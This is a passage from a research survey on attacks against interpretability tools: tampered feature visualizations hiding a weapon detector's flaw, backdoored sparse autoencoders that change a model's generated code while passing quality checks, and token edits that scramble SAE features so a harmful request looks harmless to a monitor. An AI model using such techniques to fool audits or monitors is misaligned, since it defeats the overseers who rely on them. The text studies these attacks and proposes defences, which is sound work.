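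In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) altered image classifiers to produce misleading feature visualizations, which are images optimized to activate a unit strongly. They added units to Inception-V1 so that the visualization of every unit in the last layer could be an arbitrary picture, such as the *Mona Lisa*. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different construction in ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer produce nearly the same visualization without changing accuracy. Both networks process photographs almost exactly as the originals did, but the altered visualizations no longer show what the units respond to in those photographs.

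Both constructions add parts to the network, which an auditor who knows the standard architecture could notice. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this by changing only the weights. The loss term they use to preserve the network's original behavior covers the activations of the attacked layer as well as the chosen unit, so it is stricter than one that preserves only the outputs.

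An attack on ResNet-50 made the visualization of the "wolf spider" unit resemble a Dalmatian. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.13% to 75.13%, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from everything else with an AUC of 1.00 after rounding. The altered visualizations contained the dog's eyes and spotted fur, though they didn't match the target perfectly. Results were similar for the first ten units of the output layer, so the wolf spider is unlikely to have been a lucky choice.

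The attack depended on the balance between the two terms. With $\alpha$ at 0.90 the visualization did not change, at 0.50 the accuracy dropped to 71.5%, and at 0.05 the classifier stopped working. The attack also preserved accuracy better in larger networks. Among sixteen classifiers of varying depth and width, the narrowest lost between 30 and 51 points of accuracy and the widest only 2 to 5. These were small networks trained on CIFAR-10, so the trend may not continue in models thousands of times larger, but it gives no reason to expect size to offer protection.

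Bareeva and colleagues also staged an audit. They trained a weapon detector on top of CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors, and mislabelled the training data so that the detector treated assault rifles as harmless. In the original model, the visualization of the relevant feature showed a rifle, which could lead an auditor to the flaw. In the altered model, it showed a penguin. The feature still detected rifles with an AUC of 1.00, and the detector still classified them as harmless. The feature did change somewhat, as its AUC for penguins rose from 0.50 to 0.62.

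### Sampling more widely among activating images

As a simple defence, Bareeva and colleagues propose looking at the real photographs that activate a unit as well as the synthetic picture. The attack has to preserve the unit's response to photographs, so the photographs should still reveal the original concept.

In the two test cases, the lists of the 100 most activating images before and after the attack had a Jaccard index of 0.84 for the rifle feature and 0.56 for the wolf spider unit, which means that about 91 and 72 of the 100 images were the same. No penguin appeared among the top 100 for the rifle feature. One Dalmatian appeared for the wolf spider unit, in first place, so an auditor who looked only at the top image would have seen the planted concept. In further examples, the attack changed the highest-ranked images considerably, but sampling more widely from the top of the ranking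 often recovered the original concept.

Ranking the same images with the same model twice gives the same list, so random variation between runs is not a problem for these overlaps. However, 0.56 cannot serve as an alarm threshold without a control that measures the overlap after harmless fine-tuning of a similar size. An auditor who has only the altered model cannot compute the overlap, but can notice that the photographs show spiders while the synthetic picture shows a dog. Bareeva and colleagues add that their method relies on labelled test images and may work less well on unfamiliar ones.

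The defence works because this attack changes the synthetic pictures but not the top photographs. Nanfack's earlier attack replaces the top photographs and leaves the synthetic pictures mostly intact, so comparing the two would expose it as well. An attack that changed both together would pass the comparison. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2024) introduces such an attack, ProxPulse, and reports accuracy losses of less than one point.

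Wider sampling could still recover the concept if enough of the original ranking survived. The table shows the approximate share of image pairs that kept their order, calculated from the reported values of τ.

| Attack | Model and layer | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top photographs replaced by any others | AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 0.530 | 77% | 56.2% |
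| Top photographs replaced by goldfish | AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 0.654 | 83% | 56.3% |
| ProxPulse | AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 0.746 | 87% | 56.0% |
| ProxPulse | AlexNet, layer before the last | −0.276 | 36% | 55.7% |
| ProxPulse | ResNet-50, an early layer | −0.377 | 31% | 79.6% |

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, most of the image ranking survived, so an auditor who looked well below the top images would have a fair chance of finding the original concept, although nobody tested this directly. In the layer before it, the order was closer to reversed than preserved. Wider sampling would fail there because the channels themselves had changed, and an explanation that still showed the old concept would have been wrong. The classifier's accuracy was only 0.8 points lower, so its outputs barely reflected this large internal change.

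ProxPulse may also be less dependable than its paper suggests. When Bareeva and colleagues tried it on the wolf spider unit, accuracy fell to 69.0% with one setting and 58.5% with another, and the visualizations came no closer to the Dalmatian. They were comparing ProxPulse with their own method. They also attacked a single output unit rather than a whole inner layer, so the two sets of results do not strictly conflict.

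### Circuits in image classifiers

A circuit might be harder to fake than a picture of a single unit, because it connects many units. Nanfack and colleagues tested this in AlexNet with circuits that each explain a single channel. They found each circuit by using gradients to score the filters in earlier layers and keeping the highest-scoring ones.

ProxPulse changed the channel's visualization completely, but the circuit leading to it stayed largely the same. In the circuit shown in the paper, at least half of the main channels in each earlier layer remained, and across ten circuits the scores after the attack correlated strongly with the original ones. When the circuit search kept only 30% of the parameters, the channel's original visualization came back. The attack had apparently stored the false picture in connections that contribute little to the channel's normal work, and the search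 discarded them.

A second attack, CircuitBreaker, targeted the circuit search itself. It succeeded on circuits ending in three different layers. Outside each circuit's final layer, the new ranking of filters had little in common with the old one, while AlexNet's accuracy stayed about the same. Most of these experiments attacked one circuit at a time, and the attack worked less well on several circuits together unless accuracy fell.

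This failure is harder to diagnose. The circuits extracted after the attack reproduced the channel's activations about as well as circuits from the untouched model did, at least when they kept more than half of the parameters. By the usual test of faithfulness, the new circuits therefore explain the altered model well. The attack may have moved the computation to other filters. Or each set of filters may be sufficient on its own, as with the copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues, and the attack may have changed only which set gets higher gradient scores. Running the old circuit inside the new model would help distinguish these possibilities.

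### From constructed networks to ordinary ones

Each of these attacks is an existence proof that a network can have high accuracy and a convincing but false explanation at the same time. Feature visualization therefore can't be the sole basis for an audit when the developer has a reason to cheat. But the attacks don't show how often explanations mislead in networks that nobody tampered with, and ordinary training has no term that rewards a false explanation. Geirhos and colleagues say that such manipulation may rarely be plausible, and present their constructions mainly as a reason to examine normal models.

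Geirhos and colleagues tested feature visualizations in an unmodified Inception-V1. If the visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

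So there is a mismatch between visualizations and photographs even without an attacker. This does not necessarily mean that the visualizations are wrong about what a unit detects, since a drawing of a cat can be recognisable while sharing few textures with a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level details may differ, but argue that layers thought to detect parts of objects should respond similarly to both. Their test covers only the output units of one classifier, so extending the result to inner units or language models would be risky.

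They also prove a limit on what anyone can learn from a unit's extremes. Suppose a visualization gives us the inputs where a unit $f$ is highest and lowest, along with the values $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. We want a rule that uses this information to produce a prediction $\hat f(x)$ for every other input. Always guessing the midpoint is never off by more than half the range. For any other rule there is a neural network unit, with the same extremes, for which

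$$\max_x\,\lvert f(x) - \hat f(x)\rvert \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

In the worst case, the visualization is no better than ignoring the picture and guessing the midpoint. This holds even for much simpler functions, including those that only increase. But the result concerns the worst unit and the worst input, and a typical trained unit may be far more predictable. An auditor who knows more about the network, for instance that its design forces certain units to be simple, could also do better than the theorem allows for an unknown network.

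### Altered sparse autoencoders

The attacks above tampered with the model and left the interpretability tool intact. An attacker could also tamper with an SAE, because researchers often download a finished one instead of training their own. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, altered SAEs for three language models so that putting an SAE's reconstruction back into the model changed the code that the model wrote. They did not change the language models themselves. They then used nine SAEs from different layers to check whether standard quality scores would have revealed the alteration.

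One of these scores, loss recovered, is 100% if the model predicts text as well with the SAE in place as without it, and 0% if it does as badly as when the activation is removed. For the six SAEs from Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, loss recovered changed by at most 0.53 percentage points. Reconstruction error rose by no more than 4.2% in all nine SAEs. Two scores for how selectively a user can intervene on features also changed little in most cases. The alterations were less well hidden in the three SAEs from Qwen3, where loss recovered fell in every case and dropped from 76.8% to 60.5% in one. Ahlers and colleagues trained each altered SAE only once, so it is unknown how much these scores normally vary between training runs.

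Readers can also detect a drop in the scores only if they know the original value. The unaltered SAE for one Qwen3 layer recovered just 21.5% of the loss, far less than the altered SAE whose score fell to 60.5%, so a low score by itself is poor evidence of tampering. Checking the list of active features wouldn't help either, because the alteration left the encoder unchanged, so exactly the same features are active in both SAEs for any given activation. Ahlers and colleagues suggest comparing the language model's output with and without the SAE, but they did not test how reliably this would catch an alteration that takes effect only on rare prompts.

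## Small changes of wording and sparse features

Most people who might want to mislead an interpretability tool can control only the text they enter, not the model or its SAE. If a developer uses SAE features to monitor requests, someone could word a harmful request so that its features look harmless. The most detailed study of such attacks is by Li and colleagues, first released in 2025 as *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* and published in revised form at a peer-reviewed conference in March 2026.

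### Defining robustness for text

Li and colleagues imagine a perfect list of the concepts in every text. A good SAE would give similar features to texts with similar lists, and different features to texts with different lists. Nobody has such a list, so they count edits instead. Let $d_x$ be the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another, and let $d_z$ be the distance between two sets of SAE features. For a text $x_1$ with features $z_1$, robustness depends on two searches:

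$$\max_{x_1'}\, d_z(z_1, z_1') \;\text{ with }\; d_x(x_1, x_1') \le \epsilon_x, \qquad \min_{x_2}\, d_z(z_1, z_2) \;\text{ with }\; d_x(x_1, x_2) \ge \delta_x$$

The first search looks for a few edits that change the features as much as possible. The second looks for a very different text with nearly the same features. An SAE is robust if both searches fail.

The number of edits to a sentence, $d_x$, can measure the change in its meaning, $d_c$, only if the two increase together. Li and colleagues therefore assume that $d_c$ lies between $L_1 d_x$ and $L_2 d_x$ for two positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. This is a strong assumption, because changing "bought" to "purchased" and changing it to "sold" both count as one edit, though the second changes the meaning far more. The lower limit also rules out perfect paraphrases, since a sentence reworded in ten places would have to differ in meaning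 from the original by at least $10L_1$.

Li and colleagues ran two kinds of attack, each against whole sets of features and against single features. In untargeted attacks, the goal was to move the features as far as possible from those of the original text, in any direction. In targeted attacks, it was to make them resemble the features of a second, unrelated text. Each attack either replaced one token or appended one (up to three in one setting). For whole sets, they measured similarity by the share of features that two lists had in common, instead of the Jaccard index, using lists as long as the number of features active on the unrelated text. To choose the tokens, they adapted a gradient-based search that other researchers had developed to find prompts that make chatbots produce harmful text.

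The revised study covers Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, with SAEs of about 16,000 to 131,000 features. The texts come from four datasets: harmful requests (AdvBench), news headlines (AG News), sentences from film reviews (SST2), and sentences about art and science that Li and colleagues generated themselves.

### One changed token

Changing a single token could reduce a text's overlap with its original features to roughly 20–30%, or a Jaccard index of about 0.11 to 0.18. In four examples from the paper, two unrelated texts shared 27–29% of their features before any attack, so one changed token can make a text's feature list about as different from the original as an unrelated text's list would be.

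Steering the features towards those of a chosen, unrelated text was harder. In the same four examples, the overlap with that text roughly doubled, to between 54% and 67%. Li and colleagues think that suppressing dominant features is generally easier than producing specific new ones.

Attacks on single features succeeded for over 60% of the selected features, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch a feature off. These rates depend heavily on how the features were selected. In the targeted tests, each feature had the opposite state on the unrelated text, so at least one text was known to produce the state the attacker wanted. The untargeted tests had no such condition, and their success rates were much lower. The table gives the results for news headlines reported in the first version of the paper, with ranges that cover appended and replaced tokens.

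| Attack on a single feature | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on, targeted | 57–60% | 63–64% |
| Switch off, targeted | 88–95% | 84–92% |
| Switch on, untargeted | 0% | 0% |
| Switch off, untargeted | 24–28% | 28–29% |

Li and colleagues suspect that many features in the untargeted tests were either "dead" (no input activates them) or active on almost every input. An attacker would have little use for either kind. The 90% figure applies only to features known to vary between texts, so it is not the share of the whole dictionary that an attacker can switch off.

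They also attacked a few features with clear meanings from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features and their labels. One feature in Gemma-2-9B responds to verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". It was active on "hurled" in a sentence about a man who "was stabbed several times" but grabbed a radio and threw it against a post. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched the feature off.

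### Why a synonym leaves the strongest features alone

Replacing a single word with a synonym is enough to change an SAE's output. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini to write 50 versions of a text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66–73% of the strongest features stayed the same (a Jaccard index of about 0.49 to 0.58). A synonym therefore removes about 30 percentage points of overlap, compared with 70 to 80 for the attack. The attack's search for a token may not explain the whole difference, because most of the tokens it inserts change the text more than a synonym does. A random, unrelated word would be a closer control.

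Despite this turnover, the synonyms did not switch any of the selected single features on or off in any of the five SAEs. Both results can hold because the two tests measure different parts of the ranking. For example, if 50 features are active and a synonym replaces the 15 weakest, the overlap falls to 70% but the 35 strongest features remain active. In the paper's examples, the features that the attack switched off started between ranks 3 and 16, and those it switched on started between ranks 8,000 and 18,000. None of them started close to the cutoff between active and inactive features, where a small change would be enough to switch a feature on or off.

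*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that features near the cutoff are the unstable ones. Huang, Jiang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, measured how far each active feature's score was above the cutoff, and then paraphrased the text. After paraphrasing, 94.1% of the features nearest the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. The distance to the cutoff also predicted which features would drop out at six other layers, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85. These SAEs had at most 12,288 features, far fewer than most of those that Li and colleagues attacked, but features could drop out in the same way wherever a cutoff separates features with similar scores.

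More features fall close to the cutoff when an SAE keeps more of them active. When Huang and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the SAE's reconstructions became more accurate, but the chance that a rare feature (one active on 0.5% to 5% of the sampled activations) stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. So a developer who chooses the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error may get a less stable list of features.

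Features that were not chosen for being strongly active can also fail on ordinary text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected texts that activate a feature, asked a language model to write similar ones, and checked whether the feature was active on those too. They tested 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

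The new texts seem to be fair tests of the features. In a blind comparison, human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from examples that did activate it, compared with 83% of genuine examples. The failure rate across the whole dictionary could be higher, because Tian and colleagues first excluded 79% of the features they sampled. The excluded features were very rare or often stopped activating when the text was shortened. A feature labelled "harmful requests" may therefore miss some harmful requests even if no one is trying to evade it.

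Tian and colleagues found that SAEs with more features had lower average scores. Huang and colleagues found that the number of features had almost no effect once they held $k$ fixed. The disagreement may come from scale, since the large SAEs in Tian and colleagues' study had between 65,000 and a million features.

### Paraphrase attacks in five model families

Ladner and Althoff extended the attacks to transcoders and more models. They picked one word with many dictionary senses from each of 200 test sentences from Wikipedia and looked at the features active on it. They then paraphrased the text at three levels. In a minor paraphrase, they replaced one content word before the chosen word with a synonym from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. In a medium paraphrase, they replaced every earlier content word. In a major paraphrase, a language model rewrote the sentence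 but kept the chosen word.

The table shows the Jaccard index between the 20 strongest features before and after the attack, first for the model's worst layer and then averaged over its layers.

| Model and tool | Worst layer, minor | Worst layer, medium | Worst layer, major | Average, minor | Average, medium | Average, major |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
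| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, SAE | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
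| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In their text, Ladner and Althoff emphasise falls in feature overlap of 73% for minor paraphrases and 95% for major ones. Both figures come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 SAE, which has the lowest overlap in the table at every level. Only about 2 of that layer's 20 strongest features remain after a major paraphrase. In the worst layer of the Gemma 2 SAE, overlap is 0.62 after a minor paraphrase and 0.33 after a major one, or about 15 and 10 features out of 20. Many features still change, but an auditor would have a reasonable chance of recognising the topic from 15 of the original features.

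The numbers also come from a search over possible activations, not from the paraphrased sentences themselves. Ladner and Althoff ran all the paraphrases of a sentence through the model and recorded the lowest and highest value of each activation coordinate. They treated every combination of values within these ranges as a possible input, and used a gradient search to find the one with the least overlap. If an activation had only two coordinates and two paraphrases gave (0, 0) and (1, 1), the search could also use (0, 1), although neither sentence produces it. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so the search can reach a vast number of points that may not correspond to any sentence.

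The paper's main example is a request that asks how someone could "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment. One of the minor paraphrases changes "someone" to "somebody". After the attack, only three of the original eight strongest features remained in the top eight, and four of the five that dropped out were related to biology. But the attack used a point within the range of activations that the paraphrases span, and Ladner and Althoff do not show that typing "somebody" produces the same result. A person who can only enter text would probably achieve less than the table suggests.

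Even after a deliberate search, the Gemma 2 SAE scores 0.62 in its worst layer, while Li and colleagues got only about 0.58 with ordinary synonyms for an SAE of the same size on the same model. One likely reason is that Ladner and Althoff compared only the top 20 features, while Li and colleagues compared longer lists, which can include the unstable features near the cutoff. The texts also differed, and one word makes up more of a short headline than of a Wikipedia sentence.

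### Whether the model changed too

The main objection to these results is that an SAE should give different features if the model's activations have changed. Li and colleagues argue that the activations stayed much the same and that the SAEs are fragile. To check, they trained a linear probe for each model and dataset to detect a broad property of the text, such as whether a request is harmful or a film review is positive. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 attacked texts per probe, the share of cases that the probe missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and it did not rise in 4 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. They also read the models' summaries of the original and attacked texts, and the inserted tokens rarely appeared in them.

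This shows that the activations still contained the broad topic, but not that they hardly changed. A probe measures position along a single direction, while the activations of Llama-3-8B have 4,096 coordinates. If an edit moved an activation a long way in a random direction, typically only about 1/64 of the movement would be along the probe's direction, since $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, so the probe's output could change very little.

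The comparison is also uneven, because it tests the model on a broad question and the SAE on a detailed one. A request can remain obviously harmful while dozens of details in its representation change. It would be fairer to train a second classifier on the SAE's features and see whether it still recognises harmful requests after the attack. If it did, the SAE would have kept the same broad information as the model. Measuring how far the activations moved, relative to the distance between unrelated texts, would be an even more direct test.

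The SAE's own equations give some indication of where the change comes from. Before the cutoff, feature $i$ has the score $s_i(h) = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $w_i$ is its row of the encoder matrix. If an edit moves the activation from $h$ to $h'$, the score changes by

$$\lvert s_i(h') - s_i(h)\rvert = \lvert w_i \cdot (h' - h)\rvert \;\le\; \lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert h' - h\rVert$$

A feature just above the cutoff can drop out after a tiny movement of $h$, so turnover there is weak evidence about the model. A feature well above the cutoff drops out only after a larger movement. In one example from Li and colleagues, an edit to the end of a request for shoplifting advice moved a feature from rank 5 to rank 53,728. Its score must have fallen from one of the highest to an unremarkable one, which is hard to explain unless the activation changed considerably along $w_i$. In such cases the SAE's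 output reflects a real change in the model's activations, though the model may not use that direction in later computation.

Li and colleagues also tested the attacked texts on models they had not used in the search. The texts still disrupted the features, but less strongly. Each model had its own SAE, so a quirk of one SAE cannot fully explain the effect. The inserted tokens may disturb the activations of many models.

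Ladner and Althoff, who also use formal verification to limit how far SAEs and transcoders can depart from a model, attribute more of the instability to the model. Their evidence is that 21% of minor paraphrases changed GPT-2's predicted next token. Unlike the overlaps in the table, this figure comes from real sentences. However, the predicted token is only the first entry in a ranking, so it is unstable for the same reason as features near the cutoff. If GPT-2 gives "the" a probability of 12% and "a" a probability of 11%, a negligible change can swap their order. Comparing the full probabilities before and after each paraphrase would show how many of the changes in predicted token matter. The figure also covers only GPT-2, a weak model by current standards, and larger models may treat synonyms more consistently.

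In the table, the average overlap after a major paraphrase is 0.13 for the GPT-2 SAE and 0.54 for the GPT-2 transcoder, even though both are applied to the same model. The two tools describe different things, but such a large gap is hard to explain by the model's behaviour alone. In Gemma 2, the SAE is more stable than the transcoder, so replacing SAEs with transcoders would not solve the problem in general.

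Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, studied the question without an attack. They compared the features that single words activate, mostly in the small model Gemma 3 270M, with human ratings of how typical each word is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. The overlap between feature sets was almost unrelated to these ratings, but it followed the similarities between the model's own activations. So when an SAE's features for two expressions differ more than a person would expect, the difference may already exist in the model.

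Bolik and colleagues then added adjectives to nouns. If features worked like a list of properties, "yellow shovel" should activate the features for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". Across 200 sequences of up to five adjectives, they found that the set of active features changed much more than the meaning did to a human reader. In a simpler test on artificial data with known properties, sufficiently wide SAEs did combine features in the expected way, so the design of SAEs does not always prevent this. TopK SAEs are an exception because they keep a fixed number of features active and have to drop an old one for each new one.

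### Whether the edits keep the meaning

If an edit changes what a text says, the text's features should change too. Many of Li and colleagues' example edits do change the meaning or make the text ungrammatical. "Federated sales decline in August" became "Federated defenses decline in August", and an instruction to "commit insider trading" became one to "Ethereum insider trading". In the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", the search replaced "Depot" with "UITableView", a name from iPhone programming, and the overlap fell to 23.8%. Features related to computer code would be a correct response to the edited headline. Losing three quarters of the original features seems excessive, but some loss is unavoidable because the measure compares lists of fixed length, so every new feature displaces an old one.

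*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examined four widely used methods for replacing words in attacks on language models and found that a large fraction of the replacements were ungrammatical or changed the meaning of the sentence. Methods that took synonyms from the WordNet database ignored the different senses of a word, so they could turn "the spring of 1942" into "the fountain of 1942". The attacks' automatic filters missed many of the bad replacements. Ladner and Althoff also use WordNet synonyms for their minor and medium paraphrases. If some of these have the wrong sense, part of the turnover in features and part of the 21% of changed predictions would be appropriate, because the meaning of the sentence changed.

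The synonym test by Li and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because a language model chose the replacements and could take the context into account. About 30% of the features were lost, but the selected ones were unaffected. This is probably the best available estimate of the effect of a harmless change of wording. Human ratings of the reworded texts, like those Tian and colleagues collected, would make it more reliable.

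Appended tokens are the more serious threat to a monitor because they leave the original request intact. Li and colleagues added one token, the name of a software library, to a request for a threatening letter to a minority group. The request was still clear to a reader, but the overlap with the original features fell to 20.2%. A monitor might still have caught the request, because the features that signal a threat may have been among the fifth that survived. Such edits barely affected the probes for harmful requests, but the edits were not chosen to fool those probes.

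## Worst-case inputs and circuits

A claim that a circuit performs a task covers every input in that task, but researchers usually test the claim with an average. If a circuit agrees with the full model on 97 of 100 sentences, its average score looks excellent. But the three failures, which are all an attacker needs, might share a cause, such as a component outside the circuit that matters only when certain words appear.

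*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) was an early attempt to judge known circuits by the inputs on which they perform worst. It is now dated, since two of its circuits come from GPT-2 small and the third from a four-layer model without MLPs. One circuit performs indirect object identification (the John-and-Mary task). The "greater-than" circuit completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The "docstring" circuit names the next undescribed parameter in a Python function's documentation.

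### Grading a circuit by its worst inputs

The test begins with resample ablation, which Tigges and colleagues also used. It replaces activations outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted run. Because the residual stream is a sum, the experimenter can do this one connection at a time, by subtracting a component's original contribution from the receiver's input and adding its contribution from the corrupted run. One component can therefore send original information to one receiver and corrupted information to another.

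Next comes a comparison of the two outputs. The full model $M$ gives every possible next token $v$ a probability, and so does the circuit $C$, which depends on both the original input $x$ and the corrupted input $\tilde{x}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart they are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,\tilde{x})\big) = \sum_v M_v(x)\,\ln\frac{M_v(x)}{C_v(x,\tilde{x})}$$

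The KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's output distributions is 0 when the two are identical. When the model gives almost all its probability to one word, the KL is roughly minus the natural logarithm of the circuit's probability for that word. A KL of 0.7 then means that the circuit gives the word a probability of about one half, and a KL of 5 means less than 1%.

For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired each of 1,000 original inputs with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, which gave a million pairs. They looked at the high percentiles and the maximum as well as the mean.

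| Circuit | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

On the John-and-Mary task, six of the ten worst pairs had a sentence about a kiss or a necklace. The dataset contains only eight objects, so chance would produce two or three. But the ten pairs contain only six different sentences, which weakens this evidence. One sentence about a kiss appears four times, and the worst pair involves a basketball. A breakdown of all million pairs by object is stronger evidence. In the high percentiles, the circuit did especially badly on kisses and necklaces, although it also did badly on some other objects and places. The proposed explanation is that components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones, but the study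 did not identify those components.

In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared a single corrupted input, a function with a parameter named "file". The circuit output "file" in all seven, although the word did not occur in the original input. Components outside the circuit must therefore carry information about parameter names. The greater-than circuit's top answer, by contrast, matched the model's even in its ten worst cases, so a high KL doesn't always mean a wrong answer. Its KL was highest when the original year was late in the century, which leaves few valid answers, and the corrupted year ended in 01, which allows nearly all of them.

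Some of these scores don't seem to match the outputs printed beside them. In two of the ten worst John-and-Mary pairs, the circuit's first choice was the correct name, yet the KL was above 13. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so the circuit's first choice must have a probability of at least about 1/50,000. With the full model nearly certain of the same name, the KL could hardly exceed 11. Either the score or the output must be wrong for those pairs, so the table's absolute values should be treated with some caution.

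### How many inputs a worst-case claim needs

The highest score in a sample says little about inputs outside it. A percentile is easier to pin down, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a rule for doing so. Suppose we want a number that is probably at least as high as the true $p$-th percentile of the KL, with $p$ written as a fraction. We draw $n$ independent pairs, sort their scores, and take the score a little further up the list than $p$, by a margin $\epsilon$. This number $\hat{x}_p$ is too low only if an unusually large share of our draws came from below the true percentile $x_p$, and the binomial distribution gives the chance of that:

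$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\mathrm{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)\,n\rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\big)$$

For the 95th percentile, with a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, we would need 1,282 samples. We would sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 1,231st, since 0.96 × 1,282 is 1,230.7. On average, about 1,218 scores fall below the true 95th percentile. The method fails only if at least 1,231 do, which happens less than 5% of the time.

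The rule requires independent samples, but the million pairs are not independent because each sentence appears in a thousand of them. If we count them as 1,000 independent draws, the confidence for the same percentile and margin is about 92%. The rule also does not cover the worst 5% of pairs, where an attacker would look. Covering the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236 samples, and no finite number of samples covers the maximum.

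Despite the paper's title, its inputs came from random sampling and not from a search for bad ones, so a real attack could do worse. They also came from fixed templates. A percentile for sentences about eight objects tells us nothing about a ninth. (*Certified Circuits* offers a different guarantee, about edits to the dataset used to find the circuit.)

### Whether the pairing was fair

The original studies of these circuits used a gentler form of ablation. On the John-and-Mary task, the corrupted sentence changed only the names and kept the same object and place. A component that processes only the object then has much the same activation in both runs, so ablating it changes little, and a circuit can omit it and still score well. The omission matters when the objects differ, as when the original sentence mentions a kiss and the corrupted one a drink. Mixing the inputs freely therefore tests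 the circuits under conditions they were not built for.

In reply, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point to the published explanation of the John-and-Mary circuit, in which some heads find the names, some detect which name occurs twice, and others suppress the repeated one. None of these steps depends on the object or the place. The ablation removes only information that the task doesn't require, and every sentence still follows the template.

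The reply is effective against the claim that the circuit performs the whole task by itself, but less effective against the narrower claim that the circuit explains how the model chooses between two names once it has understood the rest of the sentence. The original pairing is the right test of that narrower claim, and the paper reports those results too. With that pairing, the mean KL divergence fell to 0.59 for the John-and-Mary circuit, 1.38 for docstring and 0.08 for greater-than, with maxima of 8.83, 9.97 and 0.60 respectively.

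Most of the poor average performance therefore came from the pairing. But for the John-and-Mary circuit, the gap between the average and the worst case grew from 5.6 standard deviations with mixed pairs to 15.5 with the original pairs. A KL of 0.59 corresponds to a probability of about 55% for the right name, and a KL of 8.83 to about 1 in 7,000.

The paper's best evidence is its list of the ten sentences on which the circuit did worst in this fairer test. The sentences are all different, and seven involve a kiss or a necklace. In every one, the full model chose the right name and the circuit repeated the giver's name, as if Rachel had given a kiss to Rachel. The model and the circuit had the same weights and the same sentences, so these are failures of the explanation rather than changes in the model's computation. The greater-than circuit, by contrast, passed this test.

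### How far to trust a single score

Ablation can distort such a comparison. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) takes known circuits, makes altered versions of the same size, and checks whether the better circuit gets the better faithfulness score. On the John-and-Mary task, the score ranked an altered circuit and the known one in the wrong order in 33.9% of cases when ablation replaced activations with their averages, and in 3.9% when it replaced them with zeros. Replacing them with activations from other prompts, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did, could also favour the worse circuit.

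Any one input is also weak evidence about a circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) explains that a circuit can match the model on a single sentence by coincidence, in which case adding correct edges may worsen the match on that sentence while bringing the circuit closer to the model overall. Seven failures on inputs about kisses and necklaces are therefore more informative than the single input with the highest KL divergence.

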